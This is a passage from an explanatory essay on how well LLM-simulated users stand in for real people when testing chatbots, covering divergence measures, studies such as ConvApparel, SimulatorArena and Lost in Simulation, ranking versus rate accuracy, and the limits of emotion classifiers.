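3. *Cluster.* An algorithm sorts the real and simulated sessions together into 500 groups with similar behaviour.
4. *Compute the divergence.* For each cluster c, let P(c) be its share of the real sessions and Q(c) its share of the simulated ones. Two versions of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* then measure how far P and Q differ:

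Forward KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

Backward KL = Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / P(c)]

Forward and backward KL are both zero when each cluster has the same share of real and simulated users. Forward KL weights each cluster by its share of real users, so it rises sharply when simulated users lack a common human behaviour. Backward KL uses the share of simulated users instead, so it rises sharply when they often do something that people rarely do.

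In an invented example, people who talk to a support chatbot fall into three clusters. Half explain their problem in full, almost half write curt one-line replies, and 1% thank the chatbot in every message. Simulator A almost never produces the curt users, while Simulator B produces far too many grateful ones.

| | People | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the problem in full | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
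| Writes curt replies | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Thanks the chatbot every time | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Forward KL (natural logarithm) | 0 | **1.57** | 0.64 |
| Backward KL (natural logarithm) | 0 | 0.62 | **1.61** |

For simulator A, the curt cluster adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01), or about 1.91, to the forward KL. It has little effect on the backward KL, where its weight is only 0.01. For simulator B, the grateful cluster adds 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.01), or about 1.96, to the backward KL and almost nothing to the forward KL. The forward KL would be infinite if a simulator never produced a common behaviour, so Mehri and colleagues add a small amount to every share before calculating the KL.

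To find the lowest realistic score, they matched each real session with one from another person with a similar goal. The table gives this baseline and the scores of some of the best simulators.

| User | Coding, forward | Coding, backward | Writing, forward | Writing, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.471 |
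| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.482 | 0.489 |
| humanlm-opinion | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.514 | 0.519 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.424 |

The best scores are about ten times the baseline for coding and about 25 times for writing. UserLM-8b scores best for writing, but its developers trained it on WildChat, which is also the source of the test conversations. Its lead may come partly from overlap between the training data and the test.

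The clusters also show which behaviours simulated users get wrong. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated users lacked the terse, commanding style of some real users, and they added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks. To check that the clusters made sense to people, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 participants three descriptions at a time, two of them from the same cluster. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

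Many simulators resembled one another more than they resembled people. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, a symmetrical version of the measure (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) was below 0.10, while the lowest divergence between any simulator and real users was 0.246. If a developer repeats a test with a second prompted model and gets the same result, both results may reflect the same error.

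### A good shop assistant and a bad one

None of these comparisons varied the assistant's quality. A test is supposed to distinguish good chatbots from bad ones, so simulated users should react to a bad one roughly as people do. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *ConvApparel*, with 897 paid participants who shopped for clothes through a chatbot in 4,146 sessions.

Researchers randomly assigned about 80% of the sessions to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one. The bad assistant was told to subtly misread keywords, add irrelevant "fun facts" and return to questions the shopper had already answered. It also had a worse search engine. After each session, participants reviewed it and marked how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good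 assistant and 0.23 with the bad one. Because the assignment was random, the assistants are the likely cause of these differences.

Meshi and colleagues then built three simulated users from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt. The second also received the three most similar human sessions as examples at every turn. They fine-tuned the third on the human sessions, training it further to predict what the shoppers wrote. For the main test, which they call *counterfactual validation*, the second and third simulators had access only to human sessions with the good assistant and then talked to the bad one.

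Two simulators in *ConvApparel* adapted as people had, showing more frustration, asking for clarification more often and accepting fewer recommendations. The prompted simulator stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", according to Google's summary of the paper (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). Its prompt had said that its emotions would probably become more negative if it made no progress, and that it could leave if annoyed.

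The next table shows how much each simulator differed from people when both used the bad assistant. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Measure | Prompted | Example-fed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Number of words from the user | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
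| Statements of preference | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Accepted recommendations | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

Two random groups of people who used the good assistant differed by at most 0.095 on any measure. By that standard, even the simulators that adapted were far from people in how long they stayed. The experiment tested only one kind of bad assistant and one kind of task. A language model estimated the simulators' frustration from their text, and its estimates matched people's own reports only weakly, so the counts of turns and words are stronger evidence.

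*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) takes real conversations up to the point where the assistant challenges or endorses something the user believes, then compares the user's real next message with a simulated one. When the assistant challenged it, the main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less than people did and tended to repeat its request. Whether it objected depended mostly on whether the assistant was wrong, and it even corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like people. If the stress-support developer describes a student who is convinced that one bad exam will ruin her life, a simulator that corrects its assigned beliefs might have her abandon this one without the chatbot's help.

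*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes. It concludes that the simulators' main fault is failing to show declining willingness in the particular customers who really do lose interest, rather than being too nice in general. Making every simulated customer a little less patient would not fix this, because the wrong ones would leave.

### Where the measures disagree

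Liu and colleagues, whose emotion classifier appeared in the first section, built a framework called realsim that adds what users disclose about themselves and what they seem to know. They compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, including 62 conversations about mental health. For labels such as types of personal information, they used the total variation distance,

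TVD = 100 × ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|,

which is the percentage of labels that would have to change category for the two distributions to match.

Their most useful result for a developer is that a more detailed profile can make a simulated user less realistic in some ways. They gave GPT-5.2 either a generic description ("a human user") or one that suited the task, such as a newly diagnosed adult asking about diabetes. With the specific description, the emotions in its messages were slightly closer to people's (the distance fell from 5.2 to 2.1), but the distance for personal information rose from 58.0 to 91.5. The simulated user also wrote 2,102 words per conversation instead of 659, compared with 150 for real users. The model seems to recite a detailed profile when given one.

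UserLM was closest to people on most measures, though, again, some of the real conversations came from WildChat. But realsim can't show whether simulated users are too patient, because Liu and colleagues chose real conversations of at least four turns, made the simulated users stay for at least four, and stopped them after ten.

In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how human simulated users' messages sound, using statistics on vocabulary variety and ratings from a language model. The two measures could give different results. On a set of short clarification dialogues, the model rated messages from Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro highly, although both used a less varied vocabulary than people.

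The judge's ranking also conflicts with the User-Sim Index. The judge put Claude Sonnet 4 near the top and GPT-5 near the bottom, while Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 72.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 only 62.0. One reason may be that Hathidara and colleagues made each conversation follow a real one and judged only the user's messages, while the index also counts ratings and the agent's success. Another may be that the judge was Claude Sonnet 4 and favored its own messages. When Hathidara and colleagues had different models judge GPT-4o's messages, the scores for similarity to real users ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest. The Claude judge did agree moderately well with human raters, so its scores are still of some use.

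A language model's judgment that a simulated user sounds real is still weak evidence. On two of the four datasets, the language-model judge picked the best simulated users as more human than the actual people. Meshi and colleagues found that an untrained language model could tell real shoppers from simulated ones only 57% of the time. After training on examples, it was right 99% of the time, and a simple program that looked only at single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time.

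Other rankings change with the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and humanlm-opinion were among the closest to real users on coding, but scored only 61.7 and 46.9 on the index. The coding simulators received a broad goal, while τ-bench customers receive detailed instructions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that small specialised models such as humanlm-opinion struggle with detailed instructions. A simulator's fidelity therefore depends on its prompt and task as well as its model. A good score on shopping or coding is a reason to try a simulator for conversations about stress, but the developer would still need to compare it with people who are stressed.

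### What patient users would hide

The developer of the stress-support chatbot tested it with prompted simulated users that had detailed profiles. Prompted users were the ones that stayed polite with the bad shop assistant, and detailed profiles made GPT-5.2 disclose too much. Tests with such users could miss several of the chatbot's faults.

Simulated users who never leave early can hide the fact that a chatbot takes too long to ask an important question. For example, a chatbot for people under stress might ask about suicidal thoughts only in its twelfth reply. Every simulated user is still there to answer, because every session runs for 20 messages. If one person in ten left after each reply, only 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, would still be there for the twelfth. Most of the human shopping sessions in ConvApparel ended within three turns, although people may well stay longer to talk about stress.

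The chatbot might also repeat itself. A person who receives the same breathing exercise for the fourth time may complain or stop answering. A patient simulated user thanks the chatbot and promises to try the exercise, so the log contains no sign of a problem.

The same habit could produce some or all of the developer's main result, the fall from 60% to 20%. If simulated users tend to end with thanks and promises whatever the chatbot writes, their closing messages will contain less distress than their opening ones.

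The developer can test whether the simulated users respond to the quality of the chatbot's replies without recruiting anyone. Following ConvApparel's use of a bad assistant, the developer would write a deliberately poor version of the chatbot that ignores what users write and repeats the same advice, then run the same ten profiles against it. If flagged distress still falls to about 20%, the original result is no evidence that the chatbot helps. If distress stays near 60%, the simulated users do respond to the quality of the replies, and the developer would then need real users to find out whether people respond as strongly.

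## Whether results with simulated users predict results with people

Developers use simulated users to support three kinds of claim. For the stress-support chatbot, they might be:

- *Ranking*: version B of the chatbot helps more than version A.
- *Rate*: version B helps in 60% of sessions.
- *Groups*: version B helps students, nurses and people writing in a second language about equally.

A simulator can be good enough for ranking systems and still give misleading rates, so the developer's distress rates, which fell from 60% to 20%, may not match the rates among real people.

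### Right order, wrong numbers

Suppose the developer builds four versions of the chatbot and records the percentage of sessions in which the user reports feeling calmer. The table compares results from people with results from two invented simulators.

| Version | People | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| B | 30% | 74% | 34% |
| C | 35% | 81% | 31% |
| D | 50% | 93% | 47% |
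| Average error, in points | – | 43.8 | 3.5 |
| Kendall's τ | – | 1.00 | 0.67 |

*Kendall's τ* measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of versions that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Simulator X orders all six pairs correctly, so its τ is 1, although all its rates are more than 40 points too high. Simulator Y's rates are much more accurate, but it swaps B and C, so its τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

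Simulator X is good enough for deciding which version to release, but it would be useless for telling a clinic what to expect, since it gives 93% for version D when the real figure is 50%. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) therefore reject an earlier standard that only required a simulator to rank two systems correctly. They require the score with simulated users to be within a chosen distance ε of the score with real users.

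Rankings can survive large errors because a shared error cancels. Let S_A and S_B be the real scores of two versions, and let e_A and e_B be the simulator's errors on them. The simulated difference is then

(S_B + e_B) − (S_A + e_A) = (S_B − S_A) + (e_B − e_A).

If the simulator overrates both versions equally, the last bracket is zero. The simulator ranks the versions in the wrong order only when its errors favor the worse one by more than the real gap. Simulator Y gives B 4 points too many and C 4 too few, a difference of 8 points, which is more than the real gap of 5. The same could happen if version B wrote longer, warmer replies than version A and simulated users liked such replies more than people do. *Wrong Together* (2026) warns that a second simulator may share the error.

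Simulators should therefore do best at comparing similar systems. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* reaches that conclusion after testing nine film recommenders, but its evidence is thin. Its language-model simulator's ranking of all nine agreed only weakly with users' satisfaction (τ = 0.37). Eight of the recommenders form four pairs that share a design and differ in their training data. The paper counts three of these pairs as correctly ordered, but by the scores in its table only two are. The simulator's average error of 0.015 is also large relative to the real scores, which averaged about 0.018.

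A simulator can get the direction of a difference right and its size badly wrong. *UserArena* (2026) compared simulators with a real experiment in which an online shop tried two ways of ranking products. With 10,000 simulated shoppers, six simulators got the direction of the effect on clicks right, but they estimated its size at between 0.4% and 71% of the real effect. Two GPT-6 models overestimated it. The experiment covered only one pair of ranking methods, so a simulator guessing at random would have had a 50% chance of getting the direction right.

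### Five booking systems in 2020

Researchers saw the same pattern before language models played the users. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built 16 systems for tasks such as finding a restaurant or booking a train. They tested all 16 with an agenda-based simulator, the design with a goal and a stack, and then had 100 paid workers try each of five systems.

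| System (the paper's numbering) | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 62% |
| 16 | 48.5% | 23% |
| 11 | 47.7% | 23% |
| 13 | 40.4% | 14% |
| 6 | 27.8% | 27% |

The same system came first with simulated users and with people, by a wide margin in both tests. The simulator was much worse at predicting how the other systems would do with people. System 6, for example, came last with simulated users and second with people.

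System 6 is also the only system whose rate the simulator estimated accurately. The simulator overestimated the rates of the other four by 19 to 26 points. If it had overestimated system 6 by 25 points as well, its ranking would have matched the one from people almost perfectly.

A program judged whether the simulated sessions succeeded, while the workers judged their own, so some of the gap may come from the different standards. With 100 workers per system, the difference between 27% and 23% could easily be due to chance. Takanobu and colleagues concluded that simulation is a valid substitute for human tests early in development, even though it greatly overestimates performance. Their results support using simulation to find a clear winner, but not to choose among the other four systems.

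### SimulatorArena

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, asked whether better user profiles improve the predictions. They collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine AI assistants. In 450 of them, the assistant tutored the participant on a maths problem, and in 459 it helped to write an email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10 afterwards. The simulated version worked like this:

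1. GPT-4o played the participant, with the same problem or topic and the same assistant.
2. GPT-4o, in a separate role as grader, rated the assistant on the same scale.
3. Dou and colleagues compared these ratings with people's, using *Spearman's correlation*. It measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1.

With a plain prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the participant raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. A profile could cover what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. A simulated tutoring session with a profile cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for one with a person.

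These gains probably overstate what a developer could expect. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulator then had to match. The best tutoring profile included how the person expressed emotions such as frustration. If a tutor's confusing explanations frustrated a participant, the profile would pass that frustration on to the simulated student, who then talked to the same tutor. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the profile rather than the tutor's new replies. A developer with a new chatbot also has no such conversations to extract profiles from.

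The figures of 0.77 and 0.70 are also the best results among eight kinds of profile, and a different kind won on each task. In tutoring, the full profile reached only 0.65. In writing, simply telling the simulated user how long its messages should be, without any other profile, gave 0.71. (The length range, too, came from the human conversation.)

The result also depends on what is ranked. The headline correlations compare 27 averages, one for each of nine assistants at each of three difficulty levels or for each of three document types. Dou and colleagues also report correlations for single conversations and for the nine assistants overall.

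| What is ranked | Tutoring, plain prompt | Tutoring, best profile | Writing, plain prompt | Writing, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The last row is the relevant one for a developer choosing an assistant. For tutoring, simulated users with the plain prompt ranked the nine assistants almost exactly as people did, and adding the profile made the ranking slightly worse. For writing, the rankings were poor with either prompt, but people's ratings of seven of the nine assistants differed little, with averages between 8.45 and 8.82. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was above 0.9 with either prompt, probably because two weak assistants scored far below the others.

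The low correlations for single conversations are partly unavoidable, because people also disagree with each other. Among pairs of participants who had the same tutor and the same problem, 56% gave ratings more than a point apart.

Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, giving every assistant the same set of profiles, which removes the leakage. They did not repeat the human study for this comparison. Some assistants appear in both the human study and the later comparison, though with partly different problems. As tutors, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 8B ranked in that order in both. They scored 7.56, 7.20 and 6.70 with people, and 8.56, 8.08 and 6.48 in the simulation.

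### Lost in Simulation and its calibration error

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's success rates with different simulated users. GPT-4o was the shop's agent throughout, on all 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. It succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched to a newer simulator between two tests could mistake this nine-point rise for an improvement in the agent.

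To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how many times the agent succeeded, from zero to five. They then chose three tasks from each level, 18 in all, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers. Each person did four tasks.

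Their *calibration error* is

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human sessions at that level. For participants in the United States, the calculation runs roughly as follows, with about a sixth of the sessions at each level:

- On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. This adds 30.8/6, or about 5.1 points.
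- On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. This adds 21.0/6, or 3.5 points.
- The other four levels add about 6.5 points together, for a total of 15.1.

The overall rates look much closer, at 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with people. The simulator underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on others, and these errors partly cancel in the overall rate. They do not cancel in the calibration error, which uses absolute values.

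Even an accurate rate could mislead a developer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed sessions with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users. With people, it was responsible for 24.5%, and the participants for 62.2%. Some of the participants' mistakes may come from the role-play, since people can misread an assigned shopping task, while a real customer usually knows what they want to return.

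### Tasks that only looked hard

Part of the calibration error may come from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. If an agent completes a task 20% of the time, it will fail five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The task then counts as having a 0% success rate, and the agent will probably do better on it in the next test, whoever plays the customer. For the same reason, the agent will tend to do worse on tasks where it happened to succeed five times. This is *regression to the mean*, in which results picked for being extreme are usually less extreme when measured again.

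A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with *k* successes in five runs have an average true rate of (*k* + 1)/7.

| Successes in five runs | Rate used for sorting | Expected rate in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

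The average gap between the last two columns is 8.6 points. Under this assumption, a simulator that behaved exactly like people would still have a calibration error of about 8.6, more than half of the reported 15.1. This error would be smaller if the agent nearly always passed some tasks and nearly always failed the rest.

Seshadri and colleagues do not discuss this problem or report repeating the 18 tasks with the same prompt, which would have measured it. In their closest test, they told the simulated customer to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level. They take this as evidence that difficulty depends on the prompt. However, if true success rates are spread evenly, about 11 tasks would change level in a repeat with nothing changed.

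Regression to the mean does not explain all of the differences. The agent's average over all 115 tasks was 67.8%, so regression alone should have kept the rate for tasks at the 60% level near 60% or raised it slightly. With people, the rate for those tasks was 39.0%. This drop is better evidence of a real difference between simulated users and people, though it comes from three tasks.

An easy remedy is to sort the tasks using one set of simulated runs, then compare the results from people with those from a new set of runs. Zhou and colleagues instead reduced the problem by sorting tasks according to the agent's average success across all their simulators. The best simulator's error was then 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people.

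### Results for different groups

The sorting is less likely to explain the differences between groups, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results. The table shows the agent's success rate with each group, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Participants | Ages 18–34 | Ages 35–54 | Ages 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% (13.0) | 52.2% (11.3) | 52.1% (14.5) |
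| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% (18.9) | 39.9% (21.6) | 33.4% (20.5) |
| India | 46.2% (18.9) | – | – |
| Nigeria | 43.7% (17.6) | – | – |
| Kenya | 43.5% (15.6) | – | – |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant. Most groups had about 40 participants, but the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22, so its low rate is less certain.

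The study cannot show that dialect itself caused the gap, because it kept only white participants who described their everyday English as mostly standard and Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English. Race, or any other difference between the two groups that the study did not adjust for, could also have contributed.

The calibration errors also partly repeat information already in the success rates. The simulated success rate was 50% for every group, so it could not be right for two groups whose real rates differed by 11 points. A group with a real rate of 39.4% must have a calibration error of at least about 10.6 points, however the errors are distributed across the levels.

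A developer could try to simulate each group separately, as Seshadri and colleagues did by giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from each country. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. Some of this movement may be noise, because they sorted the tasks again each time, but the results don't suggest that the method is reliable. Simulated groups may also be too alike. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* cites work by Chen (2026) in which simulated customers showed smaller differences between groups than real ones. If the stress-support developer's simulated students and nurses do equally well, that is weak evidence that real ones would.

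### Whether a simulator has to be realistic

Simulated users can resemble people on the measures a tester checks and still predict results badly.

Bernard and Balog show that the simulator that acts most like users may not best predict their success rate. A simulator used to train a chatbot should react as people do in each situation, because the chatbot learns from those reactions, but one used for evaluation only has to produce the right score. They created five simulated populations with different levels of patience and positivity and compared them on both aims, using patterns of behaviour from five collections of real dialogues. In one comparison, the simulator whose next actions were closest to the reference users' produced a success rate 68.5 percentage points away from theirs, while the least similar simulator matched their rate exactly.

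In this demonstration, a formula decided which dialogues succeeded, including those of the "real" users, so the outcomes were invented. The exact match probably arose because the formula counted every dialogue in both populations as a success. The demonstration shows that the two aims can conflict, but not how often they do.

SimulatorArena shows that a simulated user can look human and still predict people's ratings less well than one that is easier to identify. In tutoring, the simulated students that were hardest for GPT-4o to tell from people had profiles of the participants' writing style and a limit on message length. GPT-4o's accuracy was within 5.1 points of guessing, but the correlation with people's ratings was only 0.63. The students with the highest correlation, 0.77, were easier to identify, at 14.5 points from guessing. Spelling mistakes can make a student look human without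 changing much about how a tutor responds, which probably depends more on how often the student asks for help.

Realistic behaviour is not always necessary either. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) ranked 12 search systems by having a language model judge the passages each one found. The model's ranking agreed with one based on expert judgements from NIST, the US standards institute, with a τ of 0.66 on one year's collection and 0.91 on each of the next two. The rankings still agreed when the model was given no description of the user. The same simulator wrote unrealistic messages, averaging 37.5 words instead of 12.8, but this didn't affect the ranking because it depended on judging passages. However, the experts judged relevance, so the result does not show which system people would prefer to use.

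Zerhoudi and colleagues used the simulated messages to estimate how well search would work for people, and more realistic messages gave more accurate estimates. Where real users' queries found few relevant passages, the prompted simulator overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its queries found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where people's queries found none. Telling it to write briefly reduced the overestimate to 0.087. Fine-tuning a model on real users' messages reduced it to 0.014, which was not clearly different from zero.

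A simulator therefore needs to be realistic in whatever affects the result. A ranking of systems may still be correct if the simulator's faults affect them all about equally. When a developer measures a rate for a single system, no comparison cancels the error, so the stress-support developer would need to know how readily real users report feeling better, how much they disclose and when they leave.

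## What emotion classifiers measure

The stress-support developer's main result is that an emotion classifier flagged distress in 300 of 500 opening messages and 100 of 500 closing ones. Even if the simulated users behaved exactly like people, the conclusion that the chatbot relieves distress would depend on how closely the classifier's labels match what people feel.

### From a feeling to a label

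Four different things go by the name of emotion in this kind of test:

- *Felt emotion* is what the writer experiences.
- *Expressed emotion* is what the writer puts into words, deliberately or not.
- *Emotion as read* is what another person takes the words to express. In research, this person is usually an annotator, someone who labels text for a study.
- *The classifier's label* is the output of a program that processes the text.

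The developer wants to know what users feel, but has only a reader's or program's interpretation of what they write. People can hide their feelings. A nurse who is close to breaking down might write "just a bit tired, nothing serious", and no reader or program could tell from that sentence how bad things are. Readers can also misunderstand the emotion a writer expresses, for example when the writer is being ironic. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I love morning classes", which could express joy or annoyance.

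An emotion classifier can label a polite goodbye differently from how a person would read it. Suppose a student explains the same problem four times, gets the same advice each time, and then writes "ok thanks, bye". Someone who reads the whole session will probably conclude that she gave up. A classifier given only her last message has little to base its label on except the thanks.

Researchers often validate a classifier by comparing its labels with those of annotators. That tests only the last of these three steps.

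### How often readers and writers agree

To test all three steps at once, Li and colleagues asked 123 people in the United States to upload social media posts they had written and mark the emotions in them. Other people and five language models then labelled the same 729 posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". In the table, *precision* is the share of a reader's labels that the post's writer had also chosen, and *recall* is the share of the writer's labels that the reader found. F1 combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

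| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed from the author in at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better than people because they identified more of the author's emotions, but they still missed half, and most of the labels they gave did not match the author's. Both people and models were especially bad at identifying relief, which is a problem for anyone testing a chatbot meant to provide it.

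Some authors marked one of their own posts as neutral although its wording was emotional. Their labels aren't a direct record of what they felt either, because Li and colleagues asked them which emotions the post expressed, up to a year after they had written it.

Agreement among several models is weak evidence that their labels are right. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three language models and three people checked the emotions in 1,350 narrative passages. The models were unanimous on 85.2% of the passages and the people on 62.6%. Yet the models' majority matched the people's majority on only 58.1% of all passages, and on 65.8% of those where all three models agreed. An earlier filter had rejected half of the passages in this sample, so they may have been harder than average.

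Agreement among annotators can mislead in the same way. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 participants play customers writing to what they believed was a chatbot, while human operators wrote the replies. The participants later labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three annotators labelled the same messages. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.61 with one another but only 0.21 with the participants.

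| Emotion | Agreement among annotators (alpha) | Messages that both writer and annotator marked, as a share of those either marked |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.65 | 41% |
| Gratitude | 0.96 | 28% |
| Anger | 0.55 | 23% |
| Annoyance | 0.31 | 15% |
| Joy | 0.46 | 13% |

The annotators almost always agreed with each other on gratitude, probably because "thank you" is easy to spot. But in 56% of the cases where either the writer or the annotator marked gratitude, only the annotator did, presumably because the writer was just being polite. For fear and relief, only the writer marked the emotion in more than 70% of cases. Those two emotions were rare, and the participants were acting out complaints that weren't their own, so the figures may not apply to people under real stress. Even so, thanks are most common in closing messages, and the developer's result depends on reading those correctly.

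### EmoClassifiersV1

One of the largest published uses of emotion classifiers comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the MIT Media Lab. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe a set of 25 classifiers called EmoClassifiersV1, which they ran on more than three million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. Each classifier is a question that a program puts to a language model. The set works in two tiers:

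1. A language filter first removes conversations that aren't in English.
2. Five top-level classifiers check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot.
3. Twenty sub-classifiers look for specific cues. Twelve cover the user's messages (seeking support, for example), six cover the assistant's messages (using pet names) and two cover a user's message together with the reply.
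4. Each sub-classifier belongs to one or more of the themes and runs only if at least one of those top-level classifiers has answered yes. Otherwise, the program records a "no" without asking.

The rule in step 4 saves a lot of computation, since most conversations have little emotional content. It also prevents the second tier from recovering anything the first tier misses. If the first tier catches 80% of the relevant conversations and a sub-classifier catches 80% of the cues it is given, together they catch 64%.

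The prompt for a sub-classifier contains the name of the cue, a question such as "Does the user express a fear of addiction?", and part of the conversation with the message to be judged marked. Earlier messages serve only as context. The model must answer yes, no or unsure. It must ignore emotions in fiction that the user wants help writing, and it may answer "no" when a message is too short to judge. The short-message rule is sensible for general use, but goodbyes are often very short, so a distress classifier with the same rule would tend to answer "no" on the closing messages that are hardest to read.

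Phang and colleagues validated each classifier on a small internal set of examples and don't report error rates. They recommend treating the results as descriptive statistics about how people use ChatGPT, not as precise judgements of single conversations. To check the labels further, they compared them with survey answers from about 400 users. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered more of the classifiers, including those for affection and for seeking support.

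The survey result gives some support for using the classifiers to compare groups. It is weak evidence that a particular flag is correct, because a classifier with many false alarms could produce the same result if it flagged the "friend" group more often. The users had also volunteered for the survey, and the question was about their relationship with ChatGPT, not how they felt when they wrote a given message.

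The stress-support developer couldn't simply reuse these classifiers because none of the 25 detects distress in general. The one with "distress" in its name detects whether users are upset when the chatbot is unavailable. "Seeking support" is a poor substitute because people usually stop asking for support when they say goodbye, whether or not they got any.

### What a trial with people added

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a randomized trial run by the same collaboration. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires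 measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

In an earlier sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations had the most emotional cues. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice, which would explain the earlier difference without voice making people more emotional.

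The questionnaires added information about how people were doing outside the conversations. Classifiers found empathetic replies in 47% of the chatbot's text messages and 29% of its neutral-voice messages. But after adjustment for time spent, people with the neutral voice reported slightly less loneliness than people with text (0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4) and slightly less dependence (0.07 points on a scale from 1 to 5). A developer who took empathy in the transcripts as a sign of benefit would have preferred text. The neutral voice's advantages faded with heavy use. The adjustment also weakens the comparison, because the assigned version affected how long people used the chatbot, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice.

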